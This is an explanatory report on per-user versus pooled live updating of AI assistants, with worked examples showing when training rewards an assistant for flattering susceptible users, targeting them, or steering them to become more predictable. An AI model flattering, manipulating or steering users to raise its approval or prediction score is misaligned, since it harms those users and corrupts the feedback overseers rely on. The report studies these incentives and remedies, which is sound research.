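# Per-user and pooled live updating of AI assistants, and when each rewards changing the user

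## Updating a deployed model for one user or for all

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Developers adjust the weights during training. For most chatbots, the weights then stay fixed, and everyone uses the same network until the developer releases another one. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling the model mid-chat that it did a good job does not change its weights.

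Some developers now record what people do with the model's answers, use those records to compute a change to the weights, and put the changed model back into service, sometimes within hours. A live update is a change to the weights computed from a deployed model's recent interactions with real users. Per-user updating gives each user their own weights, which change only in response to that user's interactions. Pooled updating uses everyone's interactions to change one set of weights that all users share.

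For example, Ana asks an assistant every evening what to cook, and the developer counts a success when she accepts the first dish it suggests. Over three months her acceptance rate climbs. The developer can't tell from this rate whether the model has learned that she wants something quick on weekdays or has suggested pasta so often that she now eats little else and says yes out of habit.

This ambiguity affects any model that learns from its users' reactions, because the people who supply the score can themselves change. They can become easier to predict, quicker to approve, or more dependent on the assistant. The choice between the two schemes depends on when each rewards the model for causing these changes. Nobody appears to have compared the schemes directly on this in language models. The evidence comes from experiments on one scheme at a time, from other kinds of learning systems, and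 from trials on people, so the comparison is an inference.

### The update cycle

The developer serves the model, collects signals from its users, changes the weights, and serves the model again. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, part of the manual of an open-source training system, describes this cycle for a coding assistant. The assistant suggests code, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. The software sends that verdict to a training server, which adjusts the weights and copies them back to the assistant, so the next verdicts are on the new model's suggestions. The developer then runs an A/B test, giving some users the old model and others the new one, and releases the new one only if programmers accept more of its suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that one such cycle takes about five hours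 at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in assistants.

To change weights, the training software needs the verdict as a number. The usual method is reinforcement learning: the model tries various outputs, each output earns a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded outputs more likely. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified reward for Cursor Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Say the developer wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

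0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. (The reward in the product also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of possible jumps to other places in the code.)

The formula includes p but not the reason for its value. If p rises from 0.4 to 0.6 for a programmer, the average reward rises from 0.15 to 0.35, whether the model has learned how she writes code or she has fallen into the habit of accepting whatever it suggests.

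### What each scheme stores and shares

Pooled updating requires storing only one model. If Ana accepts lentil soup, the model becomes very slightly more likely to suggest it to everybody who asks a similar question. The strength of pooling is the amount of data it provides. Jackson and colleagues say their training objective is noisy and needs large batches before it shows progress. A company can supply these batches by collecting billions of tokens (pieces of words) from all its users in each cycle.

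One user supplies far less data than all users together, and storing a full copy of the model for each user would take enormous space. Per-user schemes therefore freeze the large model and give each user an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the model. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, called matrices. A matrix W with 4096 rows and 4096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. LoRA keeps these weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to W. At rank 8, B has 4096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the network can add the two. Training adjusts only the 32,768 weights in each thin matrix, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% of the number in W. This makes the update less flexible, since BA can change W along only eight independent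 directions.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for a model small enough to run on a phone. The model has 1.7 billion weights. A rank-16 adapter on every one of its projections (the matrices that carry information through each layer) has 17.4 million weights and takes up 35 megabytes. The frozen model needs roughly 3.4 gigabytes at the same precision. Adapters for a million users would therefore need about 35 terabytes, compared with 3,400 terabytes for a million whole models. With per-user adapters, everyone shares the frozen model, and each user's conversations change only that user's adapter.

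Partial pooling covers the schemes in between, where some of the updated weights are shared by all users and the rest belong to one user or group. For example, a developer could train one adapter on everyone's replies and a smaller one on Ana's alone. The group could also be a team at work. The founders of the start-up Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, want to put a team's knowledge into the weights, which would pool the members of each team but keep teams separate.

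Chen and colleagues' system comes close to partial pooling. The vendor trains an adapter on public examples for a task such as tagging films and ships it to every phone, which then trains it further on its owner's tags. This is still per-user updating, because the shared adapter was trained on public data rather than on data from the owners. If the vendor retrained that adapter on what owners do, Ana's habits could affect the adapters on other people's phones.

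### Memory in the prompt and changes to the weights

Most of what users know as personalisation changes the model's input and leaves its weights alone. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes the methods. A chatbot's software can add earlier messages to the prompt, the text the model receives. It can also store summaries of past conversations and fetch them later, look things up in the user's documents, or build a profile of the user and include it with each question. If Ana has told her assistant that she is allergic to nuts, the software can keep that as a line of text and place it before her next question.

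Storing a memory as text has practical advantages over storing it in an adapter. Sampson and Bogen point out that ChatGPT and Gemini let users delete particular memories. Nobody can remove what an adapter has learned about pasta by deleting a single number.

The most important difference here is that a live update trains the model, strengthening whatever earned Ana's approval last time, while a stored note does not do this by itself. A note can still help an assistant influence someone, since a model that has "likes to be praised" in its prompt may well praise. Notes can also be combined with live updates. If a developer trains one pooled model on conversations that had such notes in the prompt, the model can learn to treat people differently according to their notes, even though everyone shares the same weights.

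### When the user is what changes

A user's state here means anything about the user that can change and that affects later feedback. Ana's state includes her tastes, her beliefs about nutrition, her habits, her cooking skill, and how much she relies on the assistant to plan her week.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* for a change in a learner's future inputs caused by its own behaviour. If Ana switches to pasta because the shops ran out of fish, that is an ordinary shift, but if she switches because the assistant kept suggesting pasta, the shift is auto-induced.

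Their example is a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting more accurately or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. The audience can change because individual readers' interests shift or because the readers who are hard to predict leave. The effect of users leaving matters when choosing between pooled and per-user updating. If the most adventurous cooks stop using a pooled dinner assistant, its average acceptance rate will rise. A model that serves only Ana gains nothing from losing her, since it gets no more data once she leaves.

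Such gains can exist without a learner pursuing them, and Krueger and colleagues have three terms for this. Suppose that Ana would much rather have fish tonight, but that a month of pasta suggestions would make her accept pasta nearly every time.

An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. If the assistant pushes pasta, the user refuses some suggestions this month but accepts many afterwards. Over a year this raises the score, so the incentive is present whatever the training method.

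It is *revealed* if the training procedure would teach the behaviour, given enough capacity and data, and *hidden* if it would not. This depends largely on the credit horizon, which is how long after an action feedback can still count in its favour in an update. If each update uses only Ana's reply to tonight's suggestion, fish earns the reward, pasta loses it, and the later gain from pasta is not counted. If the update also credits tonight's suggestion with her acceptances over the next three months, pasta earns more reward than fish.

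An incentive is *pursued* if the model actually acts on it. A model may not pursue a revealed incentive because it is too small, because it has too little data, or by chance. Ana provides about thirty dinners a month, and it may be very hard to detect from so few that pasta in week one led to a yes in week four. A stronger incentive can also crowd out a weaker one if the model still has a lot to gain from simply guessing better.

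Jain's formula for training Cursor Tab is short-sighted. It averages the reward over the situations programmers are in and the suggestions the model makes, and calculates how that average would change if the suggestions changed but the mix of situations stayed the same. If a suggestion makes a programmer more habit-bound next month, it gets no credit for next month's reward. On paper, then, the incentive to change the programmer is hidden from that step of training.

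One reason not to rely much on this comes from Krueger and colleagues, who found that an outer loop, a slower process that selects or tunes learners by their results, can reveal an incentive that the learner's own training hides. The A/B test in the update cycle is an outer loop. If a developer runs several versions of the dinner assistant for three months and keeps the one with the most acceptances, the winner may be the version that happened to push pasta, even though no single update rewarded it for the later effect. One remedy they tried, context swapping, rotates several learners among environments so that none benefits from changes it caused.

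The other reason is that hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour, which Krueger and colleagues note may still occur incidentally. A model that optimises only for tonight's response may learn that Ana says yes to pasta on most weekdays, suggest it on most weekdays, and so form the habit anyway. A shorter credit horizon would stop a model from pushing pasta for the sake of next month's reward but not from forming the habit incidentally, so the two cases call for different remedies.

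Changing a user does not always harm them. Krueger and colleagues describe a system that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, the drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen, which is both an auto-induced shift and the purpose of the product. They also do not want to prevent changes in people's preferences that come from good arguments or evidence. If the assistant teaches Ana to cook vegetables well and she then accepts more vegetable dishes, its score rises because she changed, and she would probably be glad of the change.

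### Training signals and the changes they could reward

The changes in users that a live update might reward depend on what the developer counts as success. Companies have described several signals besides acceptances. Kaon, a laboratory that works on personalised models, is developing rewards based on comparing predictions of what the user will do with what happens. Datawizz (2026), which sells training tools to businesses, announced a product that turns customer-support staff's edits to suggested replies into training data and treats a reopened support ticket as a failure. Jackson and colleagues track whether users send a dissatisfied follow-up message.

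| Training signal | Where it occurs | How better service improves it | How a changed user improves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prediction loss (the model's forecasts of the user miss by less) | Kaon | The model understands the person better | **More predictable:** the person's wishes or phrasing become narrower and more regular |
| Accepted suggestions | Jain; RLinf | Suggestions fit the task | **More predictable:** the person accepts the usual thing out of habit |
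| Thumbs-up | Rating buttons in chat windows | Answers are more accurate or clearer | **More approving:** the person comes to enjoy flattery, or to share the model's opinions |
| Fewer complaints, edits or reopened tickets | Jackson and colleagues; Datawizz | The model makes fewer mistakes | **More approving:** the person expects less, or stops bothering to object |
| Return visits | Hypothetical | The assistant is useful for more things | **More dependent:** the person feels unable to manage without it |
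| Share of work handed over | Hypothetical | The assistant does more of the work reliably | **More dependent:** the person loses the skill or confidence to do it |

The last column lists what each signal could reward. These entries are inferences, and none of the companies named in the table has reported that its users changed in these ways. The two hypothetical rows have weaker support, because none of these companies describes training on return visits or on the share of work that users hand over. Sampson and Bogen mention addictive behaviour among the risks of personalised assistants, but only in passing and without tying it to a training signal. The table includes these rows because both quantities are easy to measure and a business has obvious reasons to want them higher.

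Signals also correspond to changes less neatly than they appear to in the table. A person who depends on an assistant may complain less for fear of losing it, and one who accepts suggestions out of habit will also be easier to predict. No signal can distinguish between the two right-hand columns of its own row. Telling them apart requires measuring the user without the assistant, for example by checking what Ana picks from a restaurant menu or whether she can still plan a week of meals alone.

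### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Pooled live updates are used in deployed products, and Cursor's is the best-documented case. Jackson and colleagues described it in March, before SpaceX bought the company in August 2026. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), and the account from March may not apply to it now. RLinf's manual shows that anyone with the hardware can run the same cycle. Datawizz sells a slower service that lets customers decide how often to retrain.

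This remains unusual. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and give users a new model every few months. Jain's post promotes Cursor's different approach, but others describe the industry similarly. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, complained that most AI is trained in a few places and then frozen, according to Arkolith's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Bets on Models Users Can Train*. The newsletter writer msukhareva went further that month, describing models that keep learning in deployment as a matter of research. Cursor's two systems show that this claim is too strong, at least for coding.

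Separate weights for each user, by contrast, are mostly found in research. The large assistants personalise through text. Hornstein reported in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (November 2026) that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on their preferences. Sampson and Bogen found in 2025 that developers mostly fine-tune models (train them further on chosen examples) for a domain or a segment of users, and they treated fine-tuning on one person's history as a possibility. Zhang, Yang and Bergemann (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning*, reviewed the documentation of 21 large AI platforms and found that the share offering both fine-tuning and personalisation through the prompt rose from 9.5% in 2021 to 71.4% in 2025. But a customer who fine-tunes a model once on a prepared dataset is not updating it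 live. Jackson and colleagues say only that they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

Research on phones and laptops is further along. Chen and colleagues note that phone platforms already load adapters trained by vendors and app developers, while training a personal adapter on the phone itself is recent academic work. The benefit of a personal adapter varies a lot. In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on one scientist's papers to turn machine-edited paragraphs back towards his style. The output lost some of its machine-like wording, but a classifier trained to recognise the scientist's writing gave it a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53 of being his, close to chance. Chen and colleagues found a much larger benefit when they trained adapters for 19 people who tag films. Moving to a newer base model with only the vendor's general adapter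 lowered accuracy by 15.4 percentage points in one upgrade and 12.1 in another. Both studies trained the adapters on stored histories, and neither followed people whose later choices the adapter had already influenced. The essayist Gwern has proposed going further, with a model that updates in real time from one person's corrections, but this remains a proposal.

One obstacle is that new training can overwrite what a network already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another is trust. "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust," Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, adding that a model that behaves differently for different users raises security and consistency problems. Per-user weights are also hard to maintain because an adapter fits only one version of the base model. Apple, for example, changed its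 on-device model at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026.

Chen and colleagues use the old personal model to train the new one. The phone runs the old model on stored inputs and trains a new adapter to reproduce its answers, which took 38 minutes and a fifth of the battery on one current phone. For film tags, this preserved the accuracy people had before the upgrade. The method copies the old model's behaviour whatever its origin, so if a dinner assistant had persuaded Ana to eat pasta, its successor would presumably inherit that behaviour too.

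## A worked example of when changing a user pays

A small calculation can show how the choice between per-user and pooled weights affects what training rewards. Its approval rates are made up for illustration.

Ana is planning dinner parties and discusses the menus with her assistant in four weekly sessions. After each session she may press thumbs-up. In the first session the assistant can either tell her plainly that three of her five dishes are too heavy or flatter her by calling the menu brilliant. From the second session on it gives plain answers either way, so any later difference in approval comes from a change in Ana.

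A plain answer has a 0.60 chance of a thumbs-up in every session. Flattery has a 0.55 chance in the first session, because Ana wanted help and got none. But Ana is susceptible, meaning that harmful methods can lead her to give good feedback. The praise makes her fond of the assistant, and she approves of each later answer with probability 0.70, although the answers are no better. Tom, who is not susceptible, trusts the assistant a little less after the flattery and approves with probability 0.58.

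### The per-user and pooled objectives

Let π be the model's policy, the rule by which it chooses answers, and let r(u, t) be user u's average approval in session t under that policy. With a credit horizon of H sessions, the objective for user u's own weights is

J(u, π) = r(u, 1) + r(u, 2) + … + r(u, H).

For a pooled model with N users, the objective is the average of these totals:

J(pool, π) = [J(1, π) + J(2, π) + … + J(N, π)] / N.

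With a horizon of one session, flattery yields a reward of 0.55 from every user and a plain answer yields 0.60, so models don't learn to flatter under either scheme. Over four sessions, plain answers yield 2.40. Flattery yields 0.55 + 3 × 0.70 = 2.65 from Ana, which is 0.25 more than plain answers, and 0.55 + 3 × 0.58 = 2.29 from Tom, which is 0.11 less. With per-user weights, the models for Ana and every other susceptible user therefore learn to flatter, while Tom's model keeps giving plain answers.

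A pooled model that can't tell users apart has to treat them all the same way. If a share s of them is susceptible, flattery changes the pooled objective by

0.25s − 0.11(1 − s) = 0.36s − 0.11,

which is positive only when s is above 0.11/0.36, or about 31%. Below that share, the losses from people like Tom outweigh the gains from people like Ana, and everyone gets the plain answer. Above it, the model flatters everyone, including Tom, whom his own weights would have spared.

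The threshold depends on the horizon:

| Credit horizon (sessions) | Change in total from a susceptible user | Change in total from another user | Susceptible share above which a pooled model flatters everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | None |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.07 | 58% |
| 3 | +0.15 | −0.09 | 38% |
| 4 | +0.25 | −0.11 | 31% |
| 12 | +1.05 | −0.27 | 20% |

Flattery lowers the reward by 0.05 in the first session only. In each later session, it raises the reward by 0.10 with a susceptible user and lowers it by 0.02 with anyone else, so over a very long horizon the threshold approaches 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. Pooling therefore protects Ana less as the horizon grows, even if the users are no more susceptible.

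Conventional training with paid raters resembles the pooled model that can't tell people apart. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can gain only from tricks that work on average across all the raters. A model trained on its users' feedback, however, often knows a good deal about the person giving it.

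### When a pooled model can recognise susceptible users

Suppose the pooled model can tell Ana from Tom, perhaps because Ana often asks for reassurance or because a stored note describes her as anxious about cooking. It can then flatter Ana and give Tom the plain answer. The loss of 0.11 no longer applies, so the pooled objective rises by 0.25s, which is positive for any share s above zero.

Pooling averages the incentive to flatter Ana but does not remove it. In a pool of a million users, her gain of 0.25 raises the average by a four-millionth. The model can get this gain without changing how it treats anyone else, so no loss from other users offsets it. A policy that can respond differently to each user maximises the average by maximising each user's total separately, as per-user weights do. In this example, a pooled model that identifies every user correctly therefore treats each one exactly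 as a separate model would.

If 2% of users are susceptible, average total approval rises only from 2.400 to 2.405. An A/B test would need about 600,000 users in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, if all sessions are treated as independent. The model's training signal is stronger, because the difference is 0.25 within the conversations it identifies as being with users like Ana. Language models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback learned such targeting when only 2% of users were susceptible.

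The model doesn't need to recognize susceptible users perfectly either. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and 80% of them ask for reassurance, as do 2% of everyone else. About 45% of the people who ask are then susceptible. This is above the 31% threshold, so the model gains by flattering everyone who asks, even though more than half of them are like Tom and approve less as a result. The threshold therefore applies to any group the model can pick out, and a small group can exceed it even when the whole population is far below it. The same is true of a group of users who share an adapter.

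Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, prove a related result about firms that make predictions or decisions about people. They define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any of its available actions could cause. In their model, people put effort into changing their own features to get a favourable decision. The firm's power cannot exceed the average, across people, of the most each person would be willing to change. A typical rule with a single cut-off for everyone falls short of this limit because it affects people unequally. A rule that takes the person's identity as an input reaches the limit. That rule can be a single function for the whole population, so in their model, too, full personalisation doesn't require a separate system for each person. The parallel is only formal, because the people in their model respond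 strategically to a classifier and are not flattered.

Williams and colleagues expect user-specific adapters to worsen the effects they found, but they did not test this. The example supports their expectation when few people are susceptible and the pooled model recognises people badly or not at all. When recognition is good, the example predicts little difference between separate and pooled weights. If the pooled model can't recognise anyone and more than 31% of people are susceptible, separate weights flatter fewer people than pooled weights do.

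### Comparing two versions of the assistant

A one-session horizon may not be enough of a safeguard, because an A/B test is an outer loop with its own horizon. Whether the test favours flattery depends on how the developer assigns users to the versions.

Suppose a developer has two pooled versions, one that flatters everyone in the first session and one that gives plain answers throughout. Half of the users are susceptible. The developer randomly assigns each user to one version for four sessions and adds up the approvals. The flattering version averages 2.47 approvals per user (the mean of 2.65 and 2.29 for the two kinds of user), and the plain one averages 2.40, so the developer releases the flattering version.

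Now the developer reassigns every user at random before each session. In the first session, the flattering version still earns 0.55 and the plain version 0.60. After that, both versions serve the same mix of users, half of whom have been flattered. Those users approve with an average probability of 0.64 and the others with 0.60, so both versions earn 0.62 per session. The flattering version totals 0.55 + 3 × 0.62 = 2.41 and the plain version 0.60 + 3 × 0.62 = 2.46, so the plain version now wins by 0.05, its lead from the first session.

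Context swapping, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues tried, works the same way, because the next learner in an environment gets the benefit. The people have still changed, though. The plain version's total is 0.06 higher than with fixed assignment because it received users whom the other version had flattered. Reassignment is also hard to combine with per-user weights, which are meant to keep one learner with one person, because Ana's adapter would be of little use to Tom.

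Comparing fixed and reshuffled groups can also measure how much users have changed. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google used this comparison in search advertising to measure whether a change to the ads made people more or less inclined to click on ads in general. In an ordinary long A/B test, larger fluctuations in the immediate effect of the change hide this slow effect.

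One of their solutions was to treat both groups identically after the test and compare them again. Any remaining difference must come from what the groups experienced earlier. In the dinner example, this comparison takes place in sessions two to four, when everyone gets plain answers and the flattered half of the users approves at a rate of 0.64 rather than 0.60.

The other solution gave results while the test was still running. One group of browsers received the new treatment for months. A second group also received it, but Google picked its members afresh each day from a large pool that otherwise saw the old ads. Both groups saw the same thing each day, but only the fixed group had a long history with it. The difference between the groups showed how far the users had changed. In ten such studies, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

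A developer of a live-updated assistant could copy this design, but it measures only the size of a change, not whether the change is welcome. Google also measured averages over whole groups, which would hide a model that targets a few people. If the model flatters only the 2% of users who are susceptible, their later approval rises by 0.10, but the group's average rises by only 0.002.

### What the numbers assume

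The example assumes that training finds the best policy for its objective. In practice, the model would have to try flattery, and training would have to credit a thumbs-up in week three to something the model wrote in week one. Williams and colleagues tested horizons of up to ten steps and found the training so unstable that harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond what they saw with one or two steps. They attributed this to a weak training method and expected better ones to make manipulation more effective. The four-session figures therefore describe incentives that would shape a model's behaviour if the training method were capable enough, but may not do so with current methods. The example also ignores how little data one person supplies.

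It also assumes that the effect of flattery lasts. If Ana's fondness wore off after the second session, her total would be 0.55 + 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 2.45, and the gain would shrink from 0.25 to 0.05. If she instead needed fresh praise every week, the result would depend on how she rated it each time.

Finally, the example assumes that nobody leaves. If flattery drove some people away, the effect on the pooled score would depend on whether the developer totals or averages the scores of the users who remain. Alternatives also limit what a developer can do. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a firm's power over people is at most a multiple of what its service offers them beyond their best alternative. With two firms whose services are perfect substitutes, that power falls to zero. An assistant that has learned Ana's habits over months is harder to replace, so competition may protect users less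 as personalisation improves.

### Making a user easier to predict

The flattery example uses approval as the score. A model trained to predict its user can gain in another way, which needs a separate calculation.

Log loss is a common measure of prediction error. If a model gives probability q to the choice the user makes, its loss is log₂(1/q) bits, which is small for a confident correct forecast and large for a confident wrong one. Suppose Ana chooses among pasta, fish, curry and soup each evening, picks each equally often, and nothing else predicts her choice. The best forecast gives each dish 25%, so the loss is log₂ 4 = 2.00 bits every evening, and more data or computing power can't lower it.

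If Ana drifts into eating pasta on 70% of evenings and each of the other dishes on 10%, the best forecast matches those figures. Its average loss is

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.36 bits.

The drop from 2.00 to 1.36 comes entirely from the change in Ana, because the forecast was already the best possible in both cases.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a formula that separates the two sources of improvement. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of a model θ on data D, and D(θ) for the data that people produce once θ is in service. If φ is the current model, the loss of a new model θ after release is

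Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

They use "learning" to mean lowering the first term on the right, which fits the model to people as they are now. They use "steering" to mean lowering the term in square brackets, which moves people to where the model's loss is smaller.

Suppose φ gives each dish a probability of 25%, while θ gives pasta 70% and changes Ana's habits through its suggestions. On her present choices, θ has a loss of about 2.62 bits, which is worse than φ's 2.00. After her habits change, θ's loss is 1.36, so the steering term is about −1.26 bits. A developer who tests θ on stored data will reject it, but one who tries both models on live users for long enough will prefer it. Hardt and colleagues also distinguish fitting historical data from selecting by A/B test, and note that a firm using the second method can steer people towards more predictable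 behaviour.

Retraining on fresh data might not reveal the change afterwards. Each model is the best one for the data it produces, φ while Ana varies her meals and θ once she eats mostly pasta. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model performatively stable and compare the situation to an echo chamber. They review a proof that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the loss function is suitably well behaved and people's data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Ana responds strongly, so she has two stable outcomes, and which one she reaches depends on where she started and what the assistant did.

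Per-user and pooled updating reward different kinds of predictability. Suppose four people each cook a single dish every night, and no two cook the same one. Four separate models can predict their dishes with zero loss. A pooled model that can't distinguish between the people gives each dish a 25% chance, so its loss is 2.00 bits. If all four people start cooking pasta 70% of the time and each of the other three dishes 10% of the time, the pooled loss falls to 1.36 bits, but each separate model's loss rises from zero to 1.36 bits.

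A pooled model that can't tell users apart predicts better when they become more alike, even if each of them becomes less predictable. A per-user model predicts better only when its own user becomes more predictable. If the pooled model can tell everyone apart, making them more alike no longer helps. This follows from the arithmetic of log loss, but nobody appears to have tested it by comparing pooled and per-user updating.

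Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, analyse how an internet platform could lower its prediction error by pushing people towards the behaviour it predicted. They note that this can make behaviour more predictable and more uniform. In their most troubling example, a platform predicts mental health risk for a stress-reduction app. The app's maker wants to help high-risk users, but the platform could reduce its error by making its high-risk predictions come true. Shmueli and Tafti offer no new evidence that platforms do this.

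An experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) shows that an AI's accuracy can rise without the AI learning anything. The 201 participants each chose between taking one box and taking two in five consecutive rounds. After each round they saw what an AI had predicted, what they had chosen and what they had won. When the AI predicted "two boxes" every time, more people came to take two, and its accuracy rose significantly. When it always predicted "one box", accuracy stayed about the same. The experiment supports the basic mechanism with real people, but only one of the two patterns of prediction raised accuracy. Both patterns were also fixed, so no model was choosing predictions to make people more predictable.

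### Judging a user who has changed

Ana approves of the assistant more at the end of the flattery example than she did at the start. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether we judge it by her preferences before or after the change. Pooling averages over different people, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one person's earlier preferences against her later ones.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T giving the probability of each next state, and one reward function R. A Dynamic Reward Markov decision process adds a set Θ of possible conditions of the person. Each condition θ includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences,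 beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function R_θ. Here θ describes a person, whereas in the prediction formula it described a model. The rule T now gives the probability of both the next state and the person's next condition, so the system's actions can change how the person will judge the system.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates them at first and gives the first one a reward of −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each later one +100. If the system adds up the rewards Bob gives at each step, the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he had come to like them, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively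 ambiguous when, as here, no policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have.

The dinner example has the same structure on a smaller scale. Both its per-user and its pooled objective count each thumbs-up from Ana as she is in that session, which gives 2.65 for flattery and 2.40 for the plain answer. If Ana as she was in the first session judged all four, she would presumably give the later plain answers 0.60 each. Flattery would then total 0.55 + 3 × 0.60 = 2.35, which is less than 2.40, so by that standard the assistant should not flatter her.

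But we can't tell from the numbers which standard is right. Suppose the assistant had begun with a tedious lesson on chopping vegetables instead of flattery. Ana rated the lesson 0.55, came to enjoy cooking, and rated the later sessions 0.70. The numbers are the same, but most people would call this good teaching. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence on Bob seem desirable.

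They compare eight ways of defining what the system should maximise. Applied to Ana, these are:

| Objective | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each session, as Ana judges it at the time | Rewards changing her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | All sessions, as Ana judges them at the end | Ignores any objection she had before she changed |
| Initial reward | All sessions, as Ana would have judged them at the start | Can lock in her old preferences |
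| Natural shifts reward | All sessions, as judged by Ana as she would have become without the assistant | Gives no credit for helping her improve on that path, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only from policies that leave her development unchanged | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Only the present session, as Ana judges it now | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward influence that pays at once |
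| Privileged reward | All sessions, by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose them |
| ParetoUD | Only policies that every possible Ana finds at least as good as inaction, with no avoidable loss to any of them | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Carroll and colleagues found that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small constructed examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They found these problems even while assuming that the designer knows how people's preferences change and what would have happened if the system had done nothing, neither of which real developers know.

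The initial-reward objective works for Ana but can fail elsewhere. If the developer first measures her preferences after she has come to enjoy flattery, the assistant will work to keep her that way. Measuring them again later may not help, because she may still say she likes it. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him unhappy.

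The myopic objective has a similar flaw, because shortening the horizon removes some incentives to change people and creates others. In the dinner example, a one-session horizon prevented flattery only because flattery started with a loss. If flattery had earned 0.65 in the first session and 0.55 in each later one, training on a one-session horizon would have taught it, and training on a four-session horizon, with a total of 2.30, would not. Carroll and colleagues compare such cases to clickbait, which gets a click now but loses trust later. Hohnhold and colleagues report a real case in which a longer view led to restraint. After measuring the long-term effects of ads on users, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile interface by about half over two years.

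A later proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), limits influence instead of trying to define the right judge. It compares how a person's preferences develop under a policy with how they would develop under a baseline policy, and caps both the total difference over a period and the largest shift in any one step. These caps would allow the vegetable lesson if its effects stayed within them, whereas a ban on all influence would not. They would also allow a small amount of flattery, and somebody still has to choose the baseline and the caps. For a pooled model, the caps would have to apply to each person separately, because the average over all users would barely move even if the 2% who are susceptible changed a lot.

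## How much people change when a model is fitted to them

The gains in the worked example came from changes in Ana, so they are possible only if using an assistant changes real people. People might come to trust or need an assistant simply because they use it every day (exposure). They might also change more, or in other ways, when the assistant is fitted to them (personalisation).

Training can reward a change in the user only if the change depends on what the model does. If exposure alone makes Ana more approving, she will become so with her own adapter, with a pooled model, or with a model that never changes. Every answer the model could give would then earn the same increase in approval, so the increase would not lead training to favor one answer over another.

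### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, describe a trial that Google DeepMind designed to separate exposure from personalisation. On five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. All of them had first filled in a long survey about their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three arms:

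- **Control:** the chatbot knew nothing about the person and forgot each conversation.
- **Memory:** the chatbot's prompt contained a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- **Survey:** the chatbot's prompt contained a summary of the person's survey answers.

People rated both the memory chatbot (d = 0.67) and the survey chatbot (d = 0.79) as more personalised than the control. The effect size d is the difference in ratings divided by the spread in scores that the statistical analysis leaves unexplained. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

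Personalisation had much less effect on how people changed over the week. The table gives the changes per session as effect sizes.

| Measure | Change per session, control | Extra change with memory | Extra change with survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
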